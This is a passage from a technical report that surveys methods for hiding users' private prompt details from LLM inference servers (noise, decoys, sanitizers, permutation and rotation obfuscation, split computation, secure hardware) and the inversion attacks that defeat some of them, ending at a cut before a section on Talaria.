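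The experiments therefore probably used weaker noise than the formulas imply, but only the code can show how the client drew the noise. The paper's count of 26 million trained numbers for 149 types would make the vector about eight times longer and the mismatch worse. The table shows what three possibilities would mean for an attacker who has the list. It assumes the user removed one span and the attacker has narrowed it down to two types whose restoration vectors are at right angles, which puts them about 1.41 apart.

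| How the client draws the noise, with *ε* at 75 | Length of the noise | *σ* per number | Chance of picking the wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole vector, as in the formula | 299 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Separately for each head | 23 | 0.15 | Below 1 in 500,000 |
| Scaled down to the length of the signal | 1 | 0.007 | Practically zero |

The noise disturbs the model at every chosen head, but it misleads the attacker only along the few directions that separate the types. Noise weak enough for the model to still work could therefore easily be too weak to hide the diagnosis.

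Real prompts would be harder to read than this. The average test prompt in Pri-DDXPlus has about six private spans, each contributing only part of the vector. If the client draws the noise separately for each head and the spans have equal weight, each type would stand out by less than three standard deviations, and the attacker would miss some. Restoration vectors for related conditions may also lie closer together.

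### What the privacy budget allows

Zeng and colleagues prove that the probability of any particular meta vector changes by a factor of at most exp(*ε*‖*Z* − *Z*′‖) when *Z*′ replaces *Z*. *Z* and *Z*′ both have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart and the factor is at most exp(2*ε*). This limit stays the same however many words the user hides, which is an advantage over adding noise to each token, where the privacy budget grows with the text.

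With *ε* at 75, however, the limit is exp(150), or about 10⁶⁵. An interceptor who initially thinks "HIV" and "flu" are equally likely could become practically certain of one without breaking the guarantee. With *ε* at 2.01, the limit is about 56 to 1, which still allows 98% certainty. The good answers come from the setting with *ε* at 75, while 2.01 appears only in the hidden-state attack with the duplicated scores.

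Repeated messages weaken this protection too. If a patient asks 100 questions about one condition, each with fresh noise, the total budget grows from 150 to 15,000. Even with noise as strong as the formula gives, averaging the 100 vectors would cut the chance of confusing the two types in the table from 36% to about 0.02%. Reusing one noisy vector would prevent this, but the server could then recognise messages about the same condition.

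### What the remaining text and the answer reveal

If the user removes only "HIV" from the question about Anna Berg, the server still receives the name of her drug, dolutegravir. Removing the drug as well leaves "Anna Berg, 54, has and takes 50 mg of daily." The remaining words still show that she has an illness and takes a daily medicine for it, and the dose narrows down which medicine. Users therefore have to find both the secret and every clue to it.

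Removing whole sentences hides the gaps but lowers accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues also deleted 10% of the harmless text, the score on Pri-DDXPlus fell from 62.97% to 57.45%, and when they deleted 30%, it fell to 50.87%.

Software can mark the spans for users who don't want to do it themselves. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to find the types and a small language model to rewrite the prompt without them. The score hardly changed, at 62.87%. Their GPT-2 attack recovered private spans with a ROUGE-L of 0.40 from unprotected prompts but only 0.06 from the rewritten text. That is encouraging, although ROUGE-L again measures matching words rather than correct guesses about the illness.

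*R.R.* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to fill gaps. It reconstructs personal details masked in a model's training data, using what the model memorized of the original text. This would threaten a user's prompt only if the model's training data included the missing details, for instance in an earlier, unprotected prompt.

The answer is harder to protect, because PrivacyRestore works only if the answer depends on the hidden facts. In one of the paper's training examples, a patient reports chronic pancreatitis, pale stools, weight loss and a family history of pancreatic cancer. The incomplete prompt mentions only a cough and nausea. Given the full prompt, the model concludes that the patient probably has pancreatic cancer. Given the incomplete one, it concludes that the patient probably has bronchitis or pneumonia. If the meta vector works as intended, the server writes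 "pancreatic cancer" in readable text. The server's operator can also run the incomplete prompt without the vector and see how the answer changes.

Zeng and colleagues rely on random sampling to protect the answer. The model samples each token according to its scores, which gives a privacy budget of 2Δ*u*/*T* per token, where Δ*u* is the most that the input can change a score and *T* is the sampling temperature. If Δ*u* is 10 and *T* is 1, a 100-token answer has a total budget of 2,000, which is so large that the formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection. Sampling also wouldn't stop a model from outputting a diagnosis to which it assigns a probability near 1.

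### Hiding the real prompt among decoys

A client can send several versions of the prompt with different words in place of the private span, instead of removing it. *Confidential Prompting* (Gim, Li and Zhong, 2024) keeps the prompt in trusted hardware on the server and uses these decoys as a second defence, in case the operator reconstructs the prompt from data that leaves the hardware. The decoys also help disguise the answer, which the operator can read.

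A language model produces the decoys. It calculates how likely the real span is in its context and looks for alternatives that satisfy

|*P*(decoy | context) − *P*(real span | context)| < *ε*

where *ε* now stands for the permitted difference in probability. The server answers the real prompt and all *λ* decoys, and the user keeps the answer to the real one, which is the same as it would be without protection. Gim and colleagues conclude that an attacker who reconstructs every version can pick the real one with a probability of at most *ε* + 1/(*λ* + 1), provided that the language model's probabilities are accurate. For ages, an *ε* of 0.1 gave 52 decoys, so the limit is about 12%.

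This limit seems too optimistic because the rule compares probabilities by subtraction. Suppose the real span has a probability of 0.05 and each of the 52 decoys has a probability of 0.0001. All the differences are below 0.1, but the real span is 500 times as likely as any decoy. An attacker who picks the most likely version would be right about 91% of the time. A rule based on the ratio of the probabilities would avoid this but allow fewer decoys.

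Some spans have no believable decoys. In "has ___ and takes 50 mg of dolutegravir daily", almost nothing but "HIV" fits. Gim and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their system can stop and warn the user if it finds too few alternatives. But it chooses decoys for each span independently, so it might produce a version that combines "flu" with dolutegravir, which an attacker could discard at once.

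A better language model also finds fewer decoys. Llama 2 13B found 2.4 times as many decoys for place names as Llama 3, whose predictions for the gap were more confident. The longer list isn't necessarily safer, because an attacker with the better model can rule out many of its entries.

Decoys hide the content of a span but not its location, because anyone who reconstructs all the versions can see where they differ. If the user mentions the same condition in several conversations, the attacker can also look for the condition that appears in every set of versions.

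For one user, Gim and colleagues measured less than 3% extra delay with up to 8 decoys and about 30% with 128. For eight users, 16 decoys added about 25%. In ordinary split inference, the client would also have to send hidden states for every version, so 8 decoys would increase the 205 KB for the question about Anna Berg to about 1.8 MB.

*ConfusionPrompt* (2024) applies the same idea to ordinary online services, without trusted hardware. The client breaks the prompt into smaller questions, mixes each with fake ones of the same grammatical structure, and discards the answers to the fakes.

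### Changing the text before the model sees it

A text sanitizer replaces private details before the client computes any hidden states, so even an interceptor who inverts those states perfectly recovers only the altered text.

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) divides private details into two groups. The first contains names, card numbers and other details whose exact value shouldn't affect the answer. The system uses format-preserving encryption to replace each of these with another value of the same form, so the social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. The client holds the key and restores the original wherever the substitute appears in the answer. The second group contains ages, salaries and other numbers that do affect the answer. The system adds noise to these that makes nearby values more likely, and the client can't undo it.

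The question about Anna Berg might then read:

> Clara Holm, 52, has HIV and takes 48 mg of dolutegravir daily. Can she take ibuprofen?

The server can still read the diagnosis but can no longer link it to the patient. If the user marks only the medical details, PrivacyRestore hides the diagnosis but leaves the patient's identity readable. The changed dose is a separate risk, because the server's response might comment on an unusual dose that was never prescribed.

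Roy Chowdhury and colleagues deliberately leave out secrets that depend on context, such as signs of a mental illness in what somebody writes. They use a leakage function to describe what the altered text may reveal. The attacker has to tell apart the altered versions of two prompts that leak the same information, such as the type and number of their private details. So the guarantee doesn't cover the existence or position of a private span. In practice the substitutes look natural, so a reader sees no gap, but anyone who knows that the client uses the sanitizer can assume that every name is false.

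Their theorem, as printed, doesn't limit the attacker either. The attacker's advantage ranges from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), and the theorem bounds it by exp(*lε*) plus a negligible term, where *l* is the largest difference between two protected numbers. This bound is never below 1. The encryption and the noise each have well-established guarantees, so the problem may lie only in how the theorem combines them.

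The sanitizer had little effect on answers in the paper's tests. GPT-4o translated text into German about as well with it as without it, and the model answered every question correctly in a test that required looking up facts in supplied documents. These tasks suit the method, since a translation rarely depends on whose name is in the sentence.

The encryption turns a given name into the same substitute as long as the user keeps the same key. This lets the client restore names without storing a list, but it also lets the server collect everything the user asks about "Clara Holm". After enough questions about her job, town and family, the operator may be able to work out who she is.

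In *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) rewrite sentences step by step, deleting or generalizing private details while keeping the text natural. "Anna Berg, 54, has HIV" could become "A woman in her fifties has a long-term illness". A reader may not notice the missing details, but without them the server cannot determine which drugs to check against ibuprofen.

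## Disguising hidden states with secret permutations and rotations

Noise worsens the answer because the server computes on wrong numbers. A client can avoid this by disguising its vectors in a way that still lets the server compute exactly, for example by shuffling the entries of each vector into a secret order. The server returns a disguised result, and the client restores it.

### Why a server can compute on reordered vectors

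A transformer mostly computes weighted sums. With the weights (2, 3), the vector (1, 4) gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14. If the client swaps the entries and sends (4, 1), a server that holds the weights in the swapped order, (3, 2), also gets 14. Activation functions treat every entry alike, and normalisation uses averages that don't depend on order. Attention compares tokens through inner products, which stay the same if both vectors use the same order.

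Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, turn this into a system called STIP. Its three parties are a developer who owns the model, a cloud server that runs it, and the users.

1. The developer draws a random permutation *π* for the entries of the embeddings, another, *π*_c, for the vocabulary scores, and further ones for the inside of each layer.
2. The developer reorders the weights to match and sends them to the server. Each user receives the embedding table, *π* and *π*_c.
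3. The user's device looks up the embeddings of the prompt, reorders each one with *π* and sends them.
4. The server runs the reordered model and returns reordered scores, which the device puts back in order.

The result is exactly what the original model would give. STIP took 3 seconds to generate 100 tokens, while CipherGPT, a cryptographic system, needs 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to generate a single token with GPT-2.

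In STIP, the permutations of the attention queries and keys cancel out, which exposes the true attention scores to the server. *CENTAUR* (2024) avoids this with additive secret sharing, which splits each number into two random-looking parts that must be added together to recover it. The developer holds one part and the server holds the other. Non-linear steps such as normalisation are slow to compute on these parts, so for those steps the developer receives the real values in a secret order.

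*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead splits each number between the user and the model's provider. The user computes the non-linear steps on shuffled values. For normalisation and the softmax in attention, PermLLM shuffles the entries within each vector and then the order of the vectors. With PermLLM, ChatGLM-6B generates a token in about 3 seconds over a fast connection and 7 seconds over a slower one, and its output is the same as the unprotected model's.

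### The argument from the number of orderings

A vector with *n* entries has *n*! possible orderings (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so four entries have 24. For 4,096 entries, Zheng and colleagues put the number above 2^43,250, which has about 13,000 digits. Yuan and colleagues likewise argue that the server has only a 1 in *d*! chance of guessing the permutation of a vector of width *d*. *CENTAUR* also reports two failed attempts to find the permutation and an inversion attack that worked only if at least 75% of the entries stayed in place.

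But an attacker doesn't need to find the permutation. Reordering moves the numbers without changing them, so the attacker can sort the intercepted vector and each candidate's vector from smallest to largest and compare the results. In the table, the intercepted vector and the one for "HIV" come from *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a blog post by Pal, Choi and colleagues, who invented the attack. The words and the vector for "flu" were added for this report.

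| | Original order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted | (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3) | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) |
| Candidate "HIV" | (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) |
| Candidate "flu" | (0.7, −0.5, 0.1, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |

An entry-by-entry comparison makes "flu" look closer, with an L1 distance of 0.2 against 1.0 for "HIV". After sorting, "HIV" matches exactly and "flu" is still 0.2 away, so the attacker finds the word without trying any of the 24 orderings.

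Sorting can't distinguish two candidates that contain the same numbers in different orders. In the three-word model from the earlier examples, "no" is (1, 0) and "fever" is (0, 1), so both sort to (0, 1). Such coincidences are likely when hidden states have two entries but very unlikely when they have thousands.

### The attack on shuffled hidden states

Thomas and colleagues adapted their vocabulary matching to three ways of shuffling.

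If the client shuffles the tokens, the attacker can still recover their order because attention is one-way. The attacker compares each candidate with every intercepted vector. For "fever no pain", suppose the vectors arrive as (2.25, 2.25), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5). Only (0, 1) matches a word with nothing before it, and that word is "fever". The attacker removes that vector and looks for one that matches a word after "fever", which gives "no".

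If the client shuffles the entries within each vector, using a different permutation for each vector, the attacker sorts the entries before comparing vectors. If the client also shuffles the order of the vectors, the attacker sorts the entries and compares each candidate with every remaining vector.

The tests used 1,000 prompts on each model. Shuffling only the tokens gave essentially no protection, and shuffling only the entries left more than 99% of prompts fully readable in the earlier layers. The table shows the share of prompts recovered without error when both tokens and entries were shuffled.

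| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 16 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

These attacks have not broken a shuffle that mixes all the numbers of all the tokens together. PermLLM uses this kind of shuffle for activation functions, but not for normalisation or softmax.

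### What the attack means for the three systems

STIP fails completely if the model is public. The client sends reordered token embeddings, so the server can sort the values within each embedding and each row of the public embedding table, then match them to identify the tokens without running any layers. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) also concludes that STIP is insecure for open-source models.

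STIP's designers intended it for private models, and the server does not receive the embedding table. Thomas and colleagues describe two ways the server can get around this. Many models use the same table for embeddings and the output layer, and the server holds a reordered copy of the output layer. The server can also collect the vectors that users send and build its own table from them. Yuan and colleagues mention a simpler way, in which the server's operator registers as a user and receives *π*. They suggest giving groups of users, or even each user, a separately permuted copy of the model.

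The attack works on CENTAUR for much the same reasons, since it also reveals vectors with reordered entries.

Thomas and colleagues count PermLLM as broken too, but in its published form the user receives the shuffled values and gains nothing by recovering their own prompt. Zheng and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to stop the provider from matching inputs, though they thought matching would take exponential computing power. The attack matters if the user rents another machine to do their share of the work.

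### The error in the correlation proof

Yuan and colleagues and *CENTAUR* also rely on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. It is 0 if they are independent and can reach at most 1. The theorem says that

E[Corr(*x*, *xAπ*)] ≤ E[Corr(*x*, *xB*)]

where *x* is a vector, *A* a random square matrix, *π* a random permutation and *B* a random single column. On average, a mixed and shuffled vector is therefore no more correlated with the original than a single random weighted sum of its entries. The designers took this to mean that the shuffled vector reveals very little. In STIP's tests, the correlation fell from 0.14 for vectors of width 128 to 0.017 for width 8,192.

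Thomas and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't show that the prompt is safe:

- A single weighted sum can reveal a lot, because two different vectors usually have different sums. They prove a lower limit on how often the sums differ by a given amount, but have not tried to recover prompts from such sums.
- Low correlation doesn't prevent reconstruction. They prove that one pair of quantities can have a lower correlation than another and still be easier to reconstruct. A code book that gives each word a random number shows the same thing: the numbers say almost nothing about the words, but anyone with the book can read them.
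- The theorem covers single vectors. In a transformer, each vector also depends on earlier tokens, and the attack uses that.

The theorem has a further gap. It assumes that a random matrix mixes the entries before the shuffle, but STIP's client only shuffles them.

### Adding noise to shuffled vectors

Thomas and colleagues next tested whether small disturbances could defend against the attack. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of Gemma 2 2B, put a random embedding before the prompt, or rounded the model's weights. The table gives the highest ROUGE-L score the attack reached at any tested layer. Answer quality is the score on LiveBench, a general test of language models, as a percentage of the unprotected model's score. Values slightly above 100% are due to chance.

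| Disturbance | Not shuffled | Tokens shuffled | Entries shuffled | Both shuffled | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, *σ* = 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random first embedding | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
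| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Shuffling combined with weak noise looks like a good defence here, since it stopped the attack without harming the answers. Sorting discards the position of each number, and ordinary matching resists noise largely because it uses those positions.

The result for shuffled tokens is less convincing. The same noisy vectors gave a score of 0.93 in their original order, so they still identify most of their tokens. The attack probably fails because one wrong match removes a vector that it needs later. An attacker who keeps track of several possible matches might do much better, and a trained decoder that reads each vector separately would not need the order. Thomas and colleagues warn that extensions of their attack might succeed.

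### Looking for what stays the same

Sorting is one example of a more general attack. Let *T*ₖ be a disguise with secret key *k*, and let *I* be some quantity that the disguise never changes:

*I*(*T*ₖ(*h*)) = *I*(*h*) for every key *k*

The attacker computes *I* for each candidate and compares it with *I* for the intercepted vector. This doesn't require the key, so the number of possible keys doesn't affect the attack. Its success depends on how well *I* distinguishes one token from another.

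| Disguise | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Reordering the entries of a vector | The set of values |
| Reordering the tokens | The set of vectors, and which vectors depend on which |
| Rotating all vectors together | Lengths, distances and inner products |
| Replacing each token with a fixed substitute | Which tokens repeat, and how often |

The disguise must leave some quantities unchanged for the server to compute correctly. For example, the server needs the true attention scores to apply softmax, unless another party helps with that step.

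A rotation conceals more than a permutation because it changes the values themselves. One rotation turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) and (4, 3) into (4.8, −1.4). Sorting the entries no longer helps an attacker, but both vectors still have length 5, and their inner product is still 24.

### A transformer that works on rotated vectors

Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, built a transformer called ConjFormer that gives correct results on rotated vectors. The base model is public, and the client prepares a private version of it:

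1. The client replaces the separate scaling factors in each normalisation step with a single number, because scaling entries by different amounts doesn't work on rotated vectors. It then fine-tunes the model on private data.
2. It draws secret rotations, applies them to the weights of the transformer layers and uploads the result. It keeps the embedding table and output layer.
3. For each prompt, it multiplies the embeddings by a secret orthogonal matrix *U* (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and sends them. The server returns rotated final states, which the client rotates back to choose the next token.

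For a weight matrix *W*, the client uploads *Ŵ* = *OWU*ᵀ, where *O* is another secret orthogonal matrix. The server then computes

(*xU*ᵀ)*Ŵ*ᵀ = *xU*ᵀ*UW*ᵀ*O*ᵀ = *xW*ᵀ*O*ᵀ

which is the correct result in another rotated form, because *U*ᵀ*U* cancels out.

Rotation alone would not hide the tokens, because it preserves vector lengths. Yukhimchuk and colleagues found that if the client leaves the public embedding table unchanged, an attacker can recover almost 100% of tokens just by comparing these lengths. After fine-tuning, this attack recovered none.

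The strongest attack they tried looks for the rotation in the uploaded weights. In each layer, the server multiplies the uploaded key and query matrices together, which cancels *O* and leaves

*Ĝ* = *UGU*ᵀ

where *G* is the same product for the client's unrotated, fine-tuned weights. The server doesn't know *G*, but it can use the public weights as an approximation and search for the *U* that fits best across all layers. With this *U*, it rotates the client's vectors back and finds the nearest public embeddings.

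The table gives results after fine-tuning on medical abstracts.

| Model | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, ConjFormer | Tokens recovered without rotation | Tokens recovered with rotation | Right token in top 100, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.71 | 12.70 | 24.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 12.02 | 12.07 | 34.3% | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 12.51 | 12.46 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
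| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.77 | 13.62 | 14.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The rotation barely affects the model's quality. But private fine-tuning provides much of the protection, since the nearest-embedding attack recovered only 14% to 34% of tokens even without rotation. The researchers used a high learning rate to move the weights far from the public ones, so a client that fine-tunes only lightly would be easier to attack. The client also has to be able to train the model, which rules out most phones.

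The published tests use only the query and key matrices, so they leave out a promising attack on the feed-forward matrices. ConjFormer uses a permutation inside the feed-forward step, because activation functions work on each entry separately and don't give correct results on rotated vectors. Each row of the first feed-forward matrix keeps its length and its inner product with the matching column of the second. An attacker could use these numbers to match the rows with those of the public model and undo the permutation. The rotation *U* would then follow from a standard formula. Heavy fine-tuning might defeat this attack too, but the tests don't show whether it would.

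Yukhimchuk and colleagues say that ConjFormer gives no cryptographic guarantee. The server still sees lengths, distances, repeated tokens and attention scores. An attacker might learn how the rotated vectors line up with the original ones, particularly from known pairs of text and vectors. The server can also run each token's vector by itself and record its attention scores in every layer as a fingerprint. The client can't change this fingerprint by changing the rotation and has to fine-tune again instead.

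### Replacing every token with a secret substitute

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AloePri, a system from ByteDance and Nanjing University that disguises tokens instead of hidden states. The client draws a secret permutation of the vocabulary, so that "HIV" might become "carpet", and replaces every token in the prompt with its substitute before sending it. The server runs a disguised copy of the model and answers in the same code, and the client translates the answer back. AloePri therefore hides the answer as well as the prompt, unlike defences that let the server write the answer in readable text.

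The client prepares the disguised model in advance. It reorders the rows of the embedding table to match the substitutes, but the server could undo this by comparing the reordered rows with the public table. The client therefore adds noise to the embeddings and the output layer, and multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret key matrices, which also make the hidden states longer.

The key matrices are close to rotations but do not preserve lengths exactly. This makes it harder to match vectors by length, but normalisation depends on the correct length. AloePri corrects only for the average change in length, so a small error remains. All these disguises involve the same trade-off, because hiding a quantity that the model uses reduces its accuracy somewhat.

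On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 0% to 3.5% and speed stayed about the same. Lin and colleagues tested attacks that try to undo the disguise, use trained decoders, or count how often tokens appear. None recovered more than 5% of the tokens. Several older defences in their comparison reduced accuracy by more than 30%, and attackers still recovered over half the tokens.

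AloePri is still a substitution cipher that replaces words instead of letters. A cipher that replaces each letter has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, yet people solve such ciphers in newspaper puzzles by counting how often each letter appears. This is much harder with a large vocabulary, and it identifies common words first, which users have the least reason to hide. But the server can keep collecting text to count for as long as the client uses the same key. Lin and colleagues aim to protect against attackers with limited means and don't promise security in the worst case.

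### Perturbing embeddings with a user's key

*OSNIP* leaves the server's model unchanged. A trusted third party trains a small network that takes an embedding *h* and the user's key, and produces a disguised embedding *z*. Training keeps the model's predictions for *z* close to those for *h*, while making the two vectors almost perpendicular:

|cos(*h*, *z*)| ≤ *ε*

In high dimensions, almost every direction meets this condition. With 4,096 dimensions and an *ε* of 0.1, the paper's bound implies that fewer than 3 in a billion directions fail it. It should therefore be easy to find a perpendicular vector that the model treats like the original, unless such vectors are extremely rare.

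The tests covered 12 benchmarks and included nearest-embedding search and vocabulary matching. *OSNIP* reports a sharp drop in successful attacks and better results than rival methods in most settings.

However, the network scales *z* back to the original length of *h*. This keeps attention stable but preserves the length, which was enough to identify almost every token in the ConjFormer tests without fine-tuning. An attacker with the public embedding table could compare lengths in the same way. If rounding leaves several candidate tokens, the attacker could use a language model to choose between them.

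The key also protects less than it seems to. The server's model must be able to interpret *z* without the key, so the operator could instruct it to output the prompt, as with the Stained Glass Transform.

### Secret weights, known text and fresh keys

The security of these systems depends on more than the number of possible keys. STIP needs the embedding table to stay secret. ConjFormer needs the fine-tuned weights to stay secret and to differ enough from the public ones. AloePri can start from a public model, but only if its noise and key matrices stop the server from matching the disguised weights to the originals.

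All three schemes are vulnerable if the server knows some of the text. In STIP, a server that knows one prompt can compare the prompt's embeddings with the vectors it received and recover *π*, unless some entries are identical to each other throughout the prompt. It can then read every later prompt that uses the same permutation. In AloePri, a known prompt reveals the substitute for each of its tokens, so the server can recognize those tokens in later prompts. The same is true of ConjFormer's rotated embeddings if the model, like Llama, doesn't add position vectors to them. A clinic that uses a standard form, for example, gives the server known text with every request.

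Changing the key limits the damage, and Yuan and colleagues suggest doing so regularly, or even for every request. But the server's weights have to match the key, so the client would have to send a new set each time. That set is about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number, and about 671 GB for the DeepSeek model in the AloePri tests, even at one byte. The client could instead tell the server how to convert the old weights, but an attacker who later found one key could then work out the others.

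PermLLM can draw new permutations without changing the weights, because it shuffles only the values for the non-linear steps and secret-shares the rest. This makes it slower than STIP, taking about five minutes for 100 tokens instead of three seconds.

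## Dividing the computation and using trusted hardware

With noise or a secret rotation, one server still receives a vector for every token. A client can instead prevent any single operator from holding the full set in readable form, either by spreading the vectors over several machines or by having the server process them inside hardware that the server's operator cannot inspect.

### Giving each machine a few tokens

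Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade*, divide the prompt by token. Only attention mixes information between tokens, so separate machines can do everything else. Each layer takes three steps:

1. Each of several row machines holds the hidden states of its own tokens. From these it computes queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention compares and blends.
2. For every pair of row machines, an attention machine receives the queries from one and the keys and values from the other. It computes attention between those tokens only.
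3. Each row machine combines the partial results for its tokens and runs the feed-forward step.

Attention is a weighted average, so the pieces fit together exactly:

*o* = (*a*₁*o*₁ + *a*₂*o*₂ + …) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

where *o*ⱼ is the partial average from attention machine *j* and *a*ⱼ is the sum of its weights. Suppose one machine has the values 10 and 20 with weights 1 and 3, and another has the value 30 with weight 4. They return averages of 17.5 and 30, each with a total weight of 4. The row machine combines these to 23.75, the same result as averaging all three values at once. The model's output therefore doesn't change.

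### Matching with missing rows

Vocabulary matching becomes much harder when some vectors are missing. Suppose a machine running part of the earlier three-word model receives only the third vector of "fever no pain", which is (2.25, 2.25). It has to test all 27 three-word prompts, instead of the nine tests needed with the full set of vectors. Two prompts match, "fever no pain" and "no fever pain", because the order of earlier words doesn't affect this small model's vectors. Order does affect the vectors in real models, so Thomas and colleagues assume that only the right text matches.

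If the next known row is *g* positions after the last recovered token, the attacker has to test up to *V*ᵍ combinations, where *V* is the vocabulary size. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so testing every combination when *g* is 5 would require about 10²⁷ passes through the model. At a billion passes per second, that would take more than 30 billion years.

The machines take turns receiving clusters of *c* neighbouring tokens. With *α* row machines, a machine's next cluster starts *cα* positions after its last one, which leaves a gap of

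*g* = *cα* − *c* + 1

Three machines with clusters of two give a gap of 5, and eight machines with clusters of eight give a gap of 57.

The slowest search needs *V*ᵍ tests, but a faster one could handle short gaps. In the same group's earlier attack, testing likely tokens first cut the average to about 100 tests per token. If that average held for every token in a gap of 5, the search would need around 10 billion tests. That is fewer than *V*², or 66 billion, which the group treats as the most a realistic attacker could run. A gap of 57 would still need far more tests than that.

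### What one machine can read

A row machine receives the embeddings of its own tokens before the first layer, so it can read those tokens without an attack. To test how well it can guess the rest, Thomas and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 2 2B to fill in the missing text from one machine's hidden states after the first layer. The table gives its ROUGE-L scores.

| Tokens per cluster | 4 row machines | 8 row machines | 12 row machines |
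|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.290 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.191 |

Larger clusters make the missing text harder to guess, but they also give each machine longer readable passages. With clusters of eight, the first machine would receive "Anna Berg, 54, has HIV and". Its operator could read the patient's name and diagnosis without guessing anything, and a low ROUGE-L score would not reflect this leak. Clusters of one would separate the name from the diagnosis, but they would let an operator guess much more of the surrounding text.

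The attention machines are also a risk because each receives rows from two row machines. Thomas and colleagues therefore split the rows more finely for attention. With eight row machines, clusters of eight and a four-way split, an attention machine scored 0.238, close to the 0.222 of a row machine. But this divides the tokens into 32 groups and requires 1,024 attention machines, one for every pair of groups.

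All of this assumes that the machines don't share what they receive. Two evenly spaced machines out of eight together hold exactly the same rows as one machine out of four, so if they share them, the score in the table rises from 0.467 to 0.701 with clusters of one. If all eight row machines cooperate, they have the whole prompt. In a volunteer network, one person could register many machines under different names, and the client would have no easy way to notice.

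### Secret shares and encrypted numbers

Secure multi-party computation also divides the work, but each machine receives numbers that reveal nothing by themselves. To hide the number 7, the client could give one machine 19 and the other −12. If the model multiplies by 3, the machines compute 57 and −36, which add up to the right answer, 21. In a real protocol these numbers, called shares, are random, so the machines can reconstruct the input only if enough of them pool their shares.

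Multiplying the shares by known weights takes little work. Functions such as softmax take much more, because the machines can't apply them to their shares separately. MPCFormer replaces these functions with simpler ones and retrains the model to compensate, but its results are still noticeably worse. Puma, from 2023, approximates the original functions with piecewise polynomials and needs no retraining.

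Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The client encrypts its numbers so that the server can do arithmetic on them without decrypting them, and only the client can decrypt the result. The server's operator learns nothing about the prompt unless someone breaks the encryption.

Thomas and colleagues compared Cascade with two multi-party protocols on a 128-token text, with the machines connected over a wide-area network.

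| System | BERT Base | BERT Large | Traffic for BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.09 s | 0.27 s | None |
| Cascade, 4 row machines | 0.59 s | 1.57 s | 0.10 GB |
| Cascade, 8 row machines | 0.74 s | 1.58 s | 0.20 GB |
| Puma | 33.91 s | 73.72 s | 27.2 GB |
| MPCFormer | 55.32 s | 141.22 s | 32.6 GB |

With eight row machines, Cascade was about 46 times as fast as Puma. The test ran on 18 computers, but the design requires eight row machines and 64 attention machines even without finer splitting, so several of these machines must have shared a computer. A real deployment would have to avoid such sharing.

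Thomas and colleagues report that one pass of Llama 2 7B over a 128-token prompt takes around 5 minutes with Puma and 12.7 seconds with Cascade. The Cascade figure is for two row machines without finer splitting. In that setup, an attention machine that serves both row machines receives rows for every token, so it could read the whole prompt.

Puma dates from 2023, so newer protocols may well be faster. But *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) still describes both cryptographic methods as requiring a lot of computation or communication.

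### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area in a processor. The chip encrypts the area's memory and isolates it from the operating system and other programs, so the machine's operator should not be able to see what happens inside. Intel and AMD build these areas into server processors. AMD's version and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine.

The user needs to know which program the trusted hardware is running. In remote attestation, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the program (a short fingerprint that changes if the program does) and signs the hash. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and sends the prompt only if the hash is the expected one.

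The simplest design runs the entire model inside the protected area, so no hidden states leave it. This is slow because most protected areas run on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards. In tests by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B took 14 times as long inside TDX as on an unprotected graphics card. Almost all of the slowdown came from the processor, which took 13 times as long as the graphics card even without protection.

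Nvidia now sells graphics cards with a protected mode, and the large cloud companies rent them out. Batan Arachchige and colleagues say that published specifications are scarce, which makes the protection hard to assess. They also cite reports that the card's own memory is not encrypted.

Two designs from 2026 leave the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected graphics card and disguise the vectors before sending them to it. The client runs no layers and sends the encrypted prompt to the protected area. That area and the card, both inside the provider's data centre, split the computation between them.

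### Talaria's reversible mask

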